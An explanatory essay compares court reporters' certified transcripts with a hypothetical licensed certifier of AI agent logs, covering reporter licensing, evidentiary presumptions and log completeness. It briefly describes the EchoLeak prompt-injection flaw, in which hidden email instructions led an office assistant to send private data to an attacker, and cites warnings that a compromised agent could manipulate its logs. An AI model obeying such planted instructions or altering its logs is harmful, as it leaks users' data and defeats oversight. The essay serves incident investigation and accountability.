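# Court reporters, automated recording and certified logs of AI agent actions

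## Court records, AI agent logs and why anyone certifies them

A court reporter takes down every word spoken in a legal proceeding and certifies the transcript by signing a statement that it is true and correct. Many US courts now use audio recording alongside or instead of reporters. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, for instance by sending email or changing a database, without a person approving every step. The software that runs an agent usually logs its actions, and after an accident that log may be the best evidence of what happened. The company that ran the agent normally holds the log. It is an open question whether a licensed outsider, or "log certifier", could certify such a log as a reporter certifies a transcript, and the role is so far hypothetical.

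### What a court record is for

Appeal judges review what the trial judge did without hearing the witnesses again, and they begin by presuming that the judgment was correct. The person appealing has to show an error from the record. This is the main use of a verbatim record, which captures what people said word for word. Gaps in the record count against the person appealing. If something could have happened at trial that would justify the ruling, California's appeal judges presume that it did happen, and if the record is too incomplete to review, they let the judgment stand.

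A missing transcript can decide an appeal, as the California Supreme Court case *Jameson v. Desta* (2018) shows. Barry Jameson sued a prison doctor in 2002, saying that a year of treatment with the drug interferon had irreversibly damaged his eyesight. The trial court ended the case before trial three times, and the Court of Appeal reversed each time. The case reached a jury in April 2014. By then the San Diego court had stopped supplying reporters for most civil trials to save money, and Jameson, who had a waiver of court fees and took part by telephone without a lawyer, could not afford a private one. The judge threw the case out after the opening statements. On the fourth appeal, the Court of Appeal refused to consider any of Jameson's arguments against that ruling because there was no transcript. In a footnote, the California Supreme Court later quoted an older appeal ruling on the working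 rule for lawyers: "if it is not in the record, it did not happen". It held the San Diego policy invalid for people with fee waivers.

Courts still decide cases on this rule. In *Zorikova v. Lamey* (2025), the California Court of Appeal affirmed a judgment without reaching the merits of the claimed errors, again because the record was inadequate.

Under California's rules, an appellant without a transcript may instead draft a condensed narrative of the testimony. The other side responds, and the trial judge settles any disputes. Chief Justice Guerrero (2026), in *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Super. Ct*, called this process cumbersome and held that it could not systematically replace a verbatim record. The Los Angeles court alone held more than 332,000 hearings without a verbatim record in 2023.

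Courts commonly make the record in one of three ways. A stenotype reporter writes machine shorthand on a small keyboard, pressing several keys at once for a syllable or whole word. A voice writer repeats everything into a covered microphone, and speech recognition software turns the dictation into text. The third way is to record the audio and have someone type a transcript later if a party needs one. Recording is called attended if a person monitors and annotates the audio while it runs, and unattended otherwise. The federal statute that Guerrero quoted allows "shorthand, mechanical means, electronic sound recording, or any other method", but California's legislature has kept audio recording out of most civil cases. A transcript normally carries a certificate signed by an identified person, who vouches for the transcript to judges who were not in the room.

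### What an AI agent is and what its log contains

The model at the centre of an agent can only take in text and produce text. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explains in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) that a model can generate a request to use a tool, but other software, called the harness, has to carry it out.

The harness sends the model its instructions, the task and a list of available tools. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the task is finished or the harness stops it. Terminology varies, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses "scaffolding" for much the same code.

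An agent log is the stored sequence of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and usually the harness writes it. Here is an invented one, from an agent that handles orders for an online shop:

```
14:02:11  TOOL CALL    find_orders    customer=4471  status=open
14:02:12  TOOL RESULT  find_orders    A-118 (lamp), A-119 (lamp)
14:02:15  TOOL CALL    cancel_order   order=A-119
```

The log shows that the agent looked up one customer's open orders, got back two for a lamp and three seconds later requested the cancellation of the second, but it does not show why. The customer may have complained of a duplicate, or the agent may have treated two deliberate purchases as a mistake. The reader also cannot tell whether the cancellation went through, because no result follows the last call.

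A closing message to the customer would not settle that either. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering article from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by telling the user the flight is booked. Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database.

A log fit for an investigation holds a good deal more than three lines. Ezell and colleagues list:

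- the developer's standing instructions to the model and the user's own prompts
- outside material that the model received, such as web pages
- records from filters and other components of the harness
- the model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions
- timestamps, identifiers and other metadata

An AI agent's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that led to its action, so a log is better evidence of what the agent did than of why it did it.

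Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what investigators need when someone attacks an agent. An incident involving an agent spans many reasoning steps, tool calls, reads and writes of stored memory, and contacts with outside systems, whereas one involving an earlier AI system might consist of a single input and output. Their list therefore includes changes to the agent's memory, the identity under which each tool call ran, and who delegated the task to whom. In the shop example, an investigator would want to know whether the agent cancelled the order with the customer's permissions or a shop employee's.

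After harm or a near miss, an incident review examines what a system did and why. Engineers at the operator, the organisation that runs the agent, usually read the log first. Outside investigators, regulators and lawyers may want it later, but they often get much less.

Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant send private data to an attacker without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices left out the detail needed to explain it. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them and complied anyway. To find out which, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning, all of which belong in the log. Developers have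 poor incentives to share some of what they learn from this material.

Sometimes the log no longer exists. Anthropic, by the same account, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and longer where it detected violations of its usage policies. Some approved customers could arrange for no storage. The European Union's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, although amendments have delayed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that six months may still be too short, because an attacker can compromise a system in small steps that nobody recognises until later.

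### Four meanings of a trustworthy record

When people call a record trustworthy, they may mean that someone competent made it, that its maker had no stake in the matter, that nobody has altered it, or that nothing is missing. Standard definitions tend to combine these qualities. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry for *trustworthiness* notes that archivists often define the term by reliability and authenticity, and that a reliable record is one made with proper authority, by an established process, and complete in its formal elements. Ohio State University Libraries' *Trustworthy Electronic Records* includes both completeness and freedom from alteration under integrity. For agent logs, these qualities need to be assessed separately, since a log can easily have one and lack another.

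A court record depends on the competence of an identifiable person, who must follow fast speech and take it down correctly. The harness writes the entries in an agent log, so what matters is the competence of the engineers who decided what it should record and when. In the shop log, better engineers might have made sure that every tool call had a matching result, even if the result was an error.

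A court reporter's lack of a stake in the case is less clear-cut than it looks. An official reporter works for the court, but in California a litigant can hire a private reporter to make the official record, so one side may pay the reporter's fee. The problem is plainer with agent logs. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, assign the design of the logging to whoever builds the agent, and its configuration and protection to whoever deploys it. This is a sensible division of engineering work, but it gives control of the record to the organisations that an incident review may blame.

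Integrity, in the narrow sense, means that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. Software is good at checking this, because tamper-evident logs use cryptography to expose later changes.

Completeness means that every relevant event was recorded, which integrity does not guarantee. Suppose the shop's agent also sent a refund through a payment tool whose calls the harness did not log. All three entries could be exactly as the harness wrote them, but they would still mislead a reader about what the agent did.

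Court records have the same weakness. In a 1992 California case that Guerrero cited, the record lacked more than 100 bench conversations between the judge and the lawyers. Narrative statements had to replace them, because the rest of the transcript, however good, could not show what was said.

With agents, a gap in the record may be deliberate. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows how an operator reports incidents could design an attack that never appears in the reports, and that a compromised agent could itself manipulate the logs. They treat the completeness of incident reports as an unsolved research problem.

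### A person's certificate and a chip's attestation

Lawyers and engineers use "attestation" to mean different acts. In law, a person attests by signing a statement and taking responsibility for it, as a court reporter does with a certificate. In engineering, a machine attests by reporting on itself.

The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards document, describes the machine version of certification through three roles. An Attester produces "believable information about itself", a Verifier appraises that information against a policy, and a Relying Party uses the result to decide whether to trust the Attester. A bank's system, for example, could reject any machine that fails to show it is running properly. In hardware attestation, the information is a measurement of which software was running, signed by a secure chip.

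A chip in the online shop's server could sign a measurement of the harness. If it matched the approved version, an investigator could conclude that the approved harness was running at 14:02. That would rule out one kind of cheating, swapping in a harness that leaves things out. It would not show whether order A-119 was cancelled or whether the approved harness logs refunds.

A person could look into both. They could also be careless or lie, but they have a name, a lawyer can question them under oath, and they can lose their licence if they hold one. None of this is true of a chip, though nobody can bribe a chip, and it makes the measurement the same way every time.

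A log certifier would be a credentialed third party who examines an agent log and signs a certificate about it. Cryptography can already protect the entries from later changes, and a chip can identify the software that wrote them. The case for adding a human depends on whether a person's licence and signature can give the log something that software alone cannot.

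## How US court reporters qualify and keep their licence

A US court reporter qualifies mainly by taking down fast dictation and turning it into a transcript with few errors. Private associations award national credentials on this basis. Many states also issue their own licences, which some call certifications, and a state board can revoke a licence.

Prospective court reporters start with training. In California, a recognised course typically includes at least 240 hours of English, 270 hours of terminology, procedure and ethics, 25 hours of transcript preparation and 60 hours of apprenticeship, according to the Court Reporters Board of California's *2023-24 Sunset Review Report*. That list gives no figure for machine shorthand itself, though the Board compares learning it to learning a foreign language. A state-approved course usually takes four years, according to the California Senate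 Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 2783* (2026).

The Court Reporters Board of California also admits people to the exam if they hold a national credential or have worked full time for a year making verbatim records of proceedings with several speakers, according to its *Eligibility for Examination* page. Time spent typing up recordings does not count towards that year.

### The speed tests

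The National Court Reporters Association (NCRA), which represents stenotype reporters, awards the Registered Professional Reporter (RPR) credential, the usual entry-level standard. According to NCRA's *Registered Professional Reporter (RPR)* page, candidates take three five-minute dictation tests: literary text at 180 words a minute, a judge's instructions to a jury at 200, and questions and answers from testimony at 225. After the dictation, they have three minutes to attach their shorthand notes and 75 minutes to transcribe them. They need 95 percent accuracy on each test, but they can pass the three at different times.

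Five minutes of testimony at 225 words a minute is 1,125 words. The 5 percent error allowance is 56.25 words, so a candidate can make 56 errors and pass. The other two tests allow 50 errors in 1,000 words and 45 in 900. Kansas uses the same speeds for its state exam, and the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Rule 308* sets the limits at 45, 50 and 57 errors. The 57 appears to be rounded up, since 57 errors in 1,125 words is 94.93 percent accuracy, just under the 95 percent the rule requires.

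The Texas Judicial Branch's *Court Reporters Certification* page counts each wrong, omitted, added, misplaced or misspelled word as one error. A candidate who drops the "not" from "I did not see him" therefore gets the same one-error penalty as a candidate who misspells "occurred", although the first mistake reverses the testimony.

Gandy and Lincer (2021), in *Review of the National Court Reporters Association Registered Professional Reporter*, report that in 2020 the pass rates were 67 percent for the literary test, 35 percent for the jury instructions test and 23 percent for the testimony test, which is the fastest. RPR candidates also take a multiple-choice test, which 58 percent passed that year. Its 120 questions, 20 of which are unscored trial items, cover technology, industry practice and professional ethics.

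California has its own dictation exam. Four people read from a real court or deposition transcript for 15 minutes at an average of 200 words a minute, and the candidate transcribes the last ten minutes, or about 2,000 words. In 2023 the pass mark was 97.5 percent, which allowed 50 errors. According to Public.Law's copy of *Business and Professions Code section 8020.5*, it is now 95 percent, which allows 100 errors.

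The Board reports that pass rates at its in-person exam sittings ranged from 13.5 to 87.8 percent. After the exam moved online in 2020, they stayed between 50 and 58.8 percent. Small groups of candidates may explain some of the earlier variation, but a range that wide suggests that some sittings were harder than others.

### How states differ

California requires a licence to report in its state courts or take depositions, which are sessions of sworn testimony outside court. Candidates must pass the dictation exam and two written exams, one on English and one on professional practice, all within three years. The Board also checks their fingerprints against criminal records.

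Texas uses the RPR's three speeds and 95 percent pass mark, and gives candidates three hours to transcribe. It is stricter than the RPR in requiring candidates to pass all three dictations together. Kansas also requires applicants to show that other people who use the same shorthand system could readily read their notes, which matters if the reporter dies or disappears before typing the transcript.

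Some states do not license court reporters. In those states, a private title may be the only credential a reporter can show. Florida Professional Reporter, for example, is a trademark of the Florida Court Reporters Association, whose *Continuing Education Requirements (CEUs)* page sets out what holders must do to keep the title. A private association can withdraw its title, but this does not by itself stop someone from working.

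States have also disagreed about how far to trust the national tests. Gandy and Lincer, who worked for the California department that oversees licensing exams, asked a panel of licensed reporters to compare the RPR with the state's exam. The panel objected that the RPR tolerated more errors, used two voices instead of four, and required five minutes of continuous writing instead of ten. It also found that the RPR's written test covered only 31 percent of the tasks in California's professional practice exam. Gandy and Lincer recommended that California keep all three of its exams.

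The legislature later took a different view and, since 18 September 2026, has let RPR holders skip the dictation exam, though they must still pass both written papers. The Board supported the change, according to the California Legislature's Assembly analysis, *AB 2783*. The state had already lowered its own pass mark to the RPR's 95 percent, which removed one of the panel's objections, but the two exams still differed in length and number of voices.

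### Voice writers, digital reporters and transcribers

Voice writers have their own national body, the National Verbatim Reporters Association (NVRA). NVRA's *Certifications* page describes a basic credential with the same three speeds, five-minute duration and 95 percent pass mark as the RPR. California gives voice writers and stenotype reporters the same exam and the same licence, with a note of the method they used to pass. By December 2023, 16 voice writers had passed all three parts of the California exam. In Kansas, a reporter licensed in one method must apply for a further exam before using the other in court.

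Digital reporters run attended recordings, and transcribers type them up. AAERT, their professional association, has separate credentials for the two jobs. Like NCRA, AAERT counts ten hours of teaching as one continuing education unit (*CEU Program Rules*, 2023).

Only some states recognise digital reporters. Louisiana's rules, in Justia's *Louisiana Administrative Code*, mention a certified digital reporter as a distinct kind of applicant. A California bill that would have had the Board certify digital reporters and let them swear in witnesses died in committee in 2026. California allows audio recording in some minor cases when no reporter is available, so the Board may never have examined the person who produces the transcript.

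### Renewal and continuing education

To keep the RPR, a reporter must remain an NCRA member and earn 3.0 continuing education units (30 hours) every three years. NCRA's *Continuing Education Program Rules* (2023) let reporters earn up to a third of the total through other professional activities. For example, they can transcribe a recorded interview with a veteran or a Holocaust survivor, according to NCRA's magazine, JCR (2026).

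Reporters can earn credits in a wide range of subjects, including grammar, accents and dialects, medical terminology, court procedure, transcription software and ethics. Courses in marketing and retirement planning also count, as does the classroom part of a concealed-carry firearms course. The requirement sets only credit totals, so a reporter could meet it without studying dialects or ethics. Online courses must confirm that participants stayed for at least 80 percent of the session, but this reveals little about their skill.

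The Texas Judicial Branch requires ten hours of continuing education every two years, including two and a half on ethics or Texas rules. California doesn't require any to keep the licence. Its governors vetoed bills that would have made continuing education compulsory in 2008, 2011 and 2015. California's courts do require it of the reporters they employ, but this doesn't cover freelancers.

Some states enforce these rules by revoking licences. The Oklahoma Supreme Court's order *Revocation of Certificates of Certified Shorthand Reporters* (May 2022) concerned reporters whom the court had suspended that March for failing to complete their continuing education or annual renewal. Under the court's rules, any who had not corrected the lapse by 15 April lost their licences automatically.

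### What a licensing board can do

California law allows the Board to discipline reporters for fraud, dishonesty, gross negligence and breaches of impartiality or confidentiality (FindLaw, 2025). It can also discipline them for repeatedly failing to transcribe notes on time and for carelessly losing notes that a transcript depends on. For lesser breaches, the Board issues a citation with a fine, which averaged about $905 before appeal.

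In more serious cases, the Court Reporters Board of California can impose probation or revoke the licence. Its *Disciplinary and Denial Guidelines*, a draft without an effective date, recommend at least four years' probation for dishonesty and at least two for repeatedly failing to transcribe notes, with revocation as the maximum for both. A reporter who loses a licence can later ask for it back, but must satisfy the Board that they have reformed.

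The Court Reporters Board of California rarely revokes a licence. In the five fiscal years to mid-2023 it revoked 11, accepted three surrenders and put seven reporters on probation, and the state had about 5,600 active reporters at the end of that period. The usual offence is failing to deliver transcripts. In November 2025 the Board revoked the licences of two Los Angeles County reporters, one for repeatedly failing to transcribe notes and the other for failing to prepare and deliver transcripts (*Disciplinary Actions*, 2025).

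A court reporter in Altus, Oklahoma, lost their licence after the state's Court of Criminal Appeals had trouble getting usable transcripts from them in several felony cases, according to the Southwest Ledger's *License of Altus court reporter revoked*. Two of the transcripts contained clerical errors and went back for correction. In October 2020 the court told the licensing board that the reporter's conduct amounted to "habitual neglect of duty", and the board opened an investigation on 2 November. Eleven days later the court raised another unfinished transcript, from a forgery case, with the district attorney.

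Courts can revoke a reporter's licence over a single unfinished transcript. In another Oklahoma case, *State ex rel. State Board of Examiners of Certified Shorthand Reporters*, published by Justia, a reporter never finished the transcript of a criminal proceeding, ignored the complaint and did not attend the hearing. The state supreme court held that failing to complete a transcript that affects a criminal defence was enough to revoke the licence.

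Boards find it harder to handle conduct outside the job. The Lawrence Times (2024) reported on a Kansas reporter accused of trying to blackmail a former boyfriend for $2,000. The Kansas Supreme Court revoked her certification for failing to cooperate with the investigation. It also asked whether a board should bring ethics cases over an alleged crime without a conviction.

Discipline for inaccuracy depends on the reporter's notes, because the Board says it has nothing to review if someone complains after the notes are gone. California reporters may destroy deposition notes a year after producing the transcript. Official reporters must keep theirs for ten years in most criminal cases and five in civil ones. A board that licensed certifiers of AI agent logs would have the same problem much sooner if an operator deleted the logs after 30 days.

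Boards also have trouble learning about misconduct in other states because there is no national database of disciplined reporters. California therefore asks the licensing agencies of other states where an applicant has worked. Reporters have to declare any convictions when they renew their licences.

### What the credential measures and what it leaves untested

The dictation tests directly measure speed and accuracy under good conditions, because the examiner has the script and can count every departure from it. An examiner of log certifiers could similarly remove known entries from a log and check whether the candidate notices. The written papers test whether a reporter knows the vocabulary and the rules.

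It is less certain that the tests match the job. Gandy and Lincer found that NCRA had based its written test on a survey of working reporters but had no similar analysis to support its dictation tests. NCRA had not shown that passing a five-minute test at 225 words a minute predicts how someone will perform during a full day of testimony, when real witnesses mumble and talk over one another. The speeds may well be sensible, and several states use them.

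The published requirements for the RPR, Texas and Kansas dictations also do not call for a speaker of an unfamiliar dialect. When researchers tested working reporters in Philadelphia on African American English, the reporters' accuracy was well below 95 percent.

Honesty is harder to examine. A candidate can answer every ethics question correctly and still alter a transcript for a client. Criminal record checks catch some people with a history of dishonesty, though California has not fingerprinted reporters who applied for the exam before 1998. Otherwise the system relies on the threat of losing the licence, which works only if someone notices the alteration and complains.

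Reporters also do not have to prove their speed again. Individual test passes expire while a candidate is still working towards an NCRA credential, on the grounds that skills should be at their highest when the candidate finishes. But an RPR who keeps up membership and coursework can go a whole career without another dictation test, and only has to retake the skills exam if the credential lapses and stays lapsed for seven years or more before they try to get it back. Regular work probably keeps most reporters fast, but the credential is evidence of their speed when they passed.

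### Public protection and restricted supply

Economists usually defend licensing where buyers cannot judge quality until it is too late. Court reporting fits this description well, since a litigant may discover a bad transcript only on appeal. The other side also has to rely on that transcript without having chosen the reporter. California's Board argues that whether a conviction stands can depend on what the transcript contains. Until 1983 the state's courts could use unlicensed reporters when no licensed one was available, and the Board calls that practice a "folly" in its report.

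The Board also points to its low number of complaints, about 120 a year, or roughly two for every hundred active reporters. It attributes this to reporters' knowledge of the law and to a difficult exam, which makes them careful not to risk their licences. The low number is weak evidence of accuracy, because most complaints concern late or missing transcripts, which anyone can notice. A wrong word is much harder to spot when the transcript is the only record of what the witness said.

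The case against licensing is that it keeps out people who could do the work, which leaves courts short of reporters and raises prices. California's figures give this some support. In the 2022–23 fiscal year the Board issued 68 new licences, while annual renewals had fallen from 6,306 to 5,516 in four years. The dictation exam was the main obstacle. That year 57 percent of the 84 first-time candidates passed it, but only 26 percent of all 244 candidates did, which implies that about one in ten of those retaking it passed.

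California then made entry easier by licensing voice writers, accepting NVRA's dictation tests and lowering its own pass mark. The California Court Reporters Association told legislators in 2026 that the number of new licensees had risen by 230.8 percent since 2022–23. The association was sponsoring the bill to accept the RPR, so it had a reason to present the figure favourably. Still, a rise of that size suggests that the old rules had at least some effect on supply. Voice writing also takes less time to learn, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the easier exam.

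Licensing is only part of the reason courts struggle to fill reporter posts. The Board notes that courts began withdrawing reporters from civil cases in 2011, which created a thriving freelance market with uncapped appearance fees. Courts now have to compete with that market for staff, and making the exam easier to pass would not raise court pay.

Opponents of the 2026 bill worried about competition as well as standards. Protect Your Record Project, a campaign group, warned that remote work would go to some of the country's 4,776 RPR holders, most of whom live outside California and have not passed its exam. Established reporters have an interest in keeping that work even if the newcomers are just as accurate. Supporters replied that the written tests would stay and that standards would not suffer. The Senate committee's summary of the arguments includes no error rates from either side for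 reporters who qualified by the different routes. Those figures would be the best test of whether California's harder exam had made transcripts more accurate.

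## What a reporter's certificate asserts and what weight the law gives it

A court reporter's certificate is usually a sentence or two on the last page of the transcript. In federal court, judges treat a certified transcript as correct until someone shows a mistake.

### The wording, clause by clause

The Ohio Third District Court of Appeals' *Certificate (Complete transcript)* (2018) is a form for court proceedings. The reporter fills in their name, the court, the judge, the date and the number of pages, and certifies that:

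- they are the court's "duly appointed" official reporter
- the pages are "a true and complete transcript" of the proceedings
- they transcribed the proceedings themselves
- they were "personally present in the courtroom" the whole time

The reporter makes two separate promises, that the transcript is true and that it is complete. The page count lets a reader notice a missing page. Because the reporter was in the courtroom, they are also a witness, and a lawyer can question them about what they heard.

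The Ohio Third District Court of Appeals' *Certificate (Partial transcript)* (2018) also required the reporter to describe the parts that the transcript excluded. The court's *Certificate (Partial Transcript)* (2025) has no space for this, so a judge would have to look elsewhere to find out what is missing. It also doesn't state that the reporter was present and, despite its heading, has the reporter certify a "true and complete transcript".

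The federal wording is shorter. The *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, the federal courts' administrative manual, suggests that reporters certify "a correct transcript from the record of proceedings". Someone who types up another reporter's notes signs a longer version, vouching for the transcript only "to the best of my ability" because they did not hear the testimony. They also state that they have no ties to the parties and no interest in the outcome, probably because the typist may be an outsider, whereas official reporters have already sworn an oath to the court.

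Neither version mentions who swore in the witnesses. Federal reporters generally cannot administer oaths in court unless they are also notaries or deputy clerks, according to other chapters of the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2022). The reporter notes in the transcript that the witness took the oath.

A deposition has no judge or clerk in the room, so an officer, usually the reporter, swears in the witness. *Rule 30* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as published on Justia, requires an officer unless the parties agree otherwise. Under Rule 30(f), the officer must certify that the witness took the oath and that the deposition accurately records the testimony. A federal regulation on FindLaw also requires the officer to certify that they are not a lawyer for either party and have no direct or indirect interest in the outcome. The officer then seals the deposition in an envelope.

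The officer who certifies a deposition does not have to be the person who takes down the words. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, a US consular officer presiding at a deposition swears in the witness, the stenographer and any interpreter. A related regulation on FindLaw then requires the officer to certify the deposition as a true record, so the officer, having heard the testimony, in effect vouches for the stenographer's shorthand.

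### Who may not take a deposition

Under Federal Rule 28(c), a deposition officer cannot be a party's relative, employee or lawyer, cannot be related to or work for a party's lawyer, and cannot have a financial interest in the case (Justia, *Rule 28*). The December 2025 rule amendments listed by U.S. Courts did not change Rule 28 or Rule 30.

In *Ott v. Stipe Law Firm* (1996), a plaintiff swore in two deposition witnesses herself. She conceded that the depositions did not follow federal law, and the court called the practice "clearly improper" because she had an obvious financial interest in the case.

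A reporter can comply with Rule 28(c) and still depend on one side for work. A reporting firm that an insurance company hires for every case has no financial stake in any single verdict, but has good reason to keep the insurer happy. Some states have tried to address this dependence. A rule published by the Minnesota Legislature also disqualifies anyone whose contract with a party or lawyer affects their impartiality. The North Carolina General Assembly's *GS 1A-1, Rule 28* excludes contractors who work under a blanket contract, although the parties can agree to waive this.

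Such a waiver makes sense if the parties are the only people who will rely on the deposition. But a regulator or an injured outsider who needed it later would have had no say in the waiver.

Washington State requires reporting firms to offer every party the same terms, as the Washington Supreme Court's *WSR 23-09-021* (2023) explains. The state also bars reporters from certifying a deposition transcript before reviewing the final formatted version, and bars firms from altering it afterwards. Otherwise, a firm could attach an honest reporter's signature to text the reporter had never seen.

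### The witness's right to make changes

The witness can also check the transcript. If the witness or a party asks before the deposition ends, Federal Rule 30(e) gives the witness 30 days to review the transcript after the officer says it is ready. NITA's *Reading, Signing, and Making Corrections to Depositions*, a guide for trial lawyers, explains the procedure. The rule allows changes "in form or substance", but courts disagree about how much a witness can change.

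Suppose the transcript of a mechanic's deposition reads "I didn't check the brakes", and the mechanic changes it to "I checked the brakes". The reporter may have misheard, or the mechanic may have realised how damaging the answer was. *A Deposition Is Not a Take Home Examination* (Ruehlmann, 2012) found that some courts accept any change, even one that contradicts the original answer, while others accept only corrections of transcription errors. Macchiaroll and Tarm describe a middle position, which allows changes that clarify or explain an answer. According to NITA, most courts allow substantive changes but may reject one if the witness gives an inadequate reason.

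Macchiaroll and Tarm also give the arguments on both sides. Witnesses are less likely to misrepresent the facts deliberately when they answer on the spot, and lawyers may influence their later changes. On the other hand, the rule's text plainly includes the word "substance", and courts have other ways to deal with abuse.

New York State Senate's *Signing deposition; physical preparation; copies* puts the witness's changes at the end of the deposition, with the witness's reasons, so a reader can compare the old answer with the new one. If the witness hasn't signed within 60 days, the parties can use the deposition as if it were signed. In Texas, South Texas College of Law's *Rule 203.2. Certification* (1998) requires the officer to state in a sworn certificate when the transcript went to the witness or their lawyer, and whether and when the witness returned it.

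### "It was said" and "it is true"

A reporter certifies that someone spoke certain words, not that the words were true. If a mechanic lied about a car's brakes, a correct transcript will include that false statement.

U.S. Courts tells federal court reporters to transcribe misstatements and bad grammar as spoken. Reporters normally drop stutters and false starts, but they must keep any that affect the meaning. When a judge orders testimony struck, the jury must normally ignore it, but the testimony and the order both stay in the transcript.

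If a witness uses an interpreter, the transcript contains the interpreter's English. If the interpreter mistranslates "cousin" as "brother", a transcript with "brother" in it is still correct. The lawyers and the judge are responsible for describing important gestures aloud. If a witness nods and nobody mentions it, the nod may not appear in the transcript.

A certified agent log would have the same limit. In the online shop example, the order database returned two open orders for a lamp. A certifier could at most certify that the harness received this result. The database might have been wrong if, for example, the customer had placed only one order.

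### The presumption of correctness

Under the federal statute 28 U.S.C. 753(b), a certified transcript is "prima facie a correct statement" of the testimony and proceedings. This means that courts presume the transcript is correct, and anyone who disputes it needs evidence of a mistake.

An uncertified transcript gets no such presumption, even if it is accurate. Federal reporters can sell lawyers a realtime feed, which is a draft that software produces from the reporter's shorthand as people speak. U.S. Courts requires every page of the draft to be labeled as unedited and tells reporters not to attach a certificate. The draft cannot serve as the record on appeal. California law, as published on FindLaw, also bars people from citing a rough draft of a deposition as the certified transcript. James Publishing's *Handling Federal Discovery*, a guide for lawyers, warns that a deposition transcript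 without the required certificate may be unusable.

The federal statute also lets challengers check a transcript against the reporter's notes. Reporters must certify their original shorthand notes and file them with the court clerk, who keeps them for at least ten years. U.S. Courts requires them to file within 90 days after the proceeding. Anyone can inspect the notes and the clerk's copy of the transcript for free during office hours. A transcript counts as official only if it comes from certified notes or another certified original.

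Most people cannot read shorthand, so someone challenging a transcript may need another reporter's help. Software translates the keystrokes using the reporter's own dictionary, and courts may require reporters to file a copy of that dictionary. The U.S. Courts allow others to use it only if the reporter cannot produce a transcript, so it does little to help someone who disputes a word.

### A transcript error in *United States v. Carter*

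The Second Circuit's *United States v. Carter* (1965) shows how the presumption can fail. According to the transcript of a drug trial, a New York detective testified that he took a taxi back to a street corner, "where Bob, Lee and I entered my automobile". A federal narcotics agent had not mentioned Bob being there. In closing arguments, the defence used this contradiction to attack the agent's credibility.

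The trial judge checked his own notes and told the reporter to check the shorthand. The reporter said that the shorthand was indistinct and that he had read it as "where Bob" when he dictated the transcript. After looking again, he said that it showed "whereupon" and that any other reporter would agree. The detective had not mentioned Bob in that sentence.

The judge refused to declare a mistrial. He said he would explain the mistake to the jury and gave the lawyers more time for their closing arguments. The jury convicted both defendants, who argued on appeal that correcting the transcript had violated section 753(b). The Second Circuit held that "prima facie" clearly implies that a transcript can be corrected. If the defence had insisted on "where Bob", it might well have been entitled to cross-examine the reporter and call an expert witness. The court added that a mistrial might be necessary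 in another case, if a lawyer had reasonably relied on a mistake so heavily that an explanation could not undo the damage.

The correction seems to have started with the judge's notes. "Where Bob" made sense in the sentence, so nobody reading the transcript alone would have had a reason to doubt it. The shorthand was weaker evidence than it might seem, because the same reporter had read the same indistinct marks in two ways, the second time after the judge had questioned the first reading. But the shorthand notes still existed, and the defence could have asked another reporter to read them.

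### The playback certificate for audio

Less than three months after *Carter*, Congress passed *Public Law 89-163* (1965), which let reporters make and certify sound recordings in addition to their shorthand. For hearings at which criminal defendants hear the charges, enter a plea or are sentenced, a reporter who certified and filed a recording no longer automatically had to type a transcript. The certified recording was also admissible as evidence of what happened at the hearing.

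Reporters now use a form called AO 35, the U.S. Courts' *Certificate of Official Court Reporter* (2010). They list the defendants and hearings on the recording, and certify that they were in the courtroom and made the recording as part of their normal work. They also certify that they have played it back and that:

- it is "a true and correct record of the proceedings"
- it is "sufficiently intelligible" on a particular machine or in a particular format, which they name
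- someone could transcribe it "without undue difficulty"

A machine makes the recording, and a reporter who was at the hearing listens to it and signs the certificate. Playing it back could reveal a dead microphone or a corrupted file. It might also reveal a missing passage, if the reporter compares the audio with the shorthand notes. The form does not require that comparison or specify how much of the recording the reporter must play.

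Congress rewrote the law in 1982 to let judges use audio without a reporter, according to the amendment notes to *28 USC 753*. The current text no longer includes the sentence that made certified recordings admissible, and its presumption of correctness covers only transcripts. But reporters can still file a certified recording instead of a transcript for the same kinds of hearing, and U.S. Courts still requires them to attach form AO 35.

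Federal district courts have their own procedures. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Electronic Storage of Notes & Audio Files* requires official reporters to submit their notes and audio by the tenth of the following month, with a signed certification. Reporters must identify the hearing and the file, but do not have to state whether they played the recording. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, a supervisor checks that reporters have filed either a transcript or a recording as the rules require. These procedures suggest that certified recordings are still in use, but do not show how often reporters choose them over transcripts.

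Reporters can refuse to certify someone else's recording. In *Alcorn v. City of Chicago* (2020), a plaintiff wanted to record a deposition on Zoom, but the reporter had been hired only to take shorthand and declined to certify the video. The federal court rejected the plan, which would have produced a certified transcript and an uncertified video that the plaintiff wanted to use on equal terms. The reporter would not have been responsible for editing or storing the video. The court said that a certified videographer should certify it.

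The Washington Supreme Court published a proposal that relied on *Alcorn* and would require video operators to certify that the recording is correct and complete and that they have no financial interest in the case. Byers & Anderson, the litigation services firm that submitted the proposal, had a commercial interest in the change because its industry sells video recording. Its concern is still reasonable, because a lawyer who controls the only video also represents a client.

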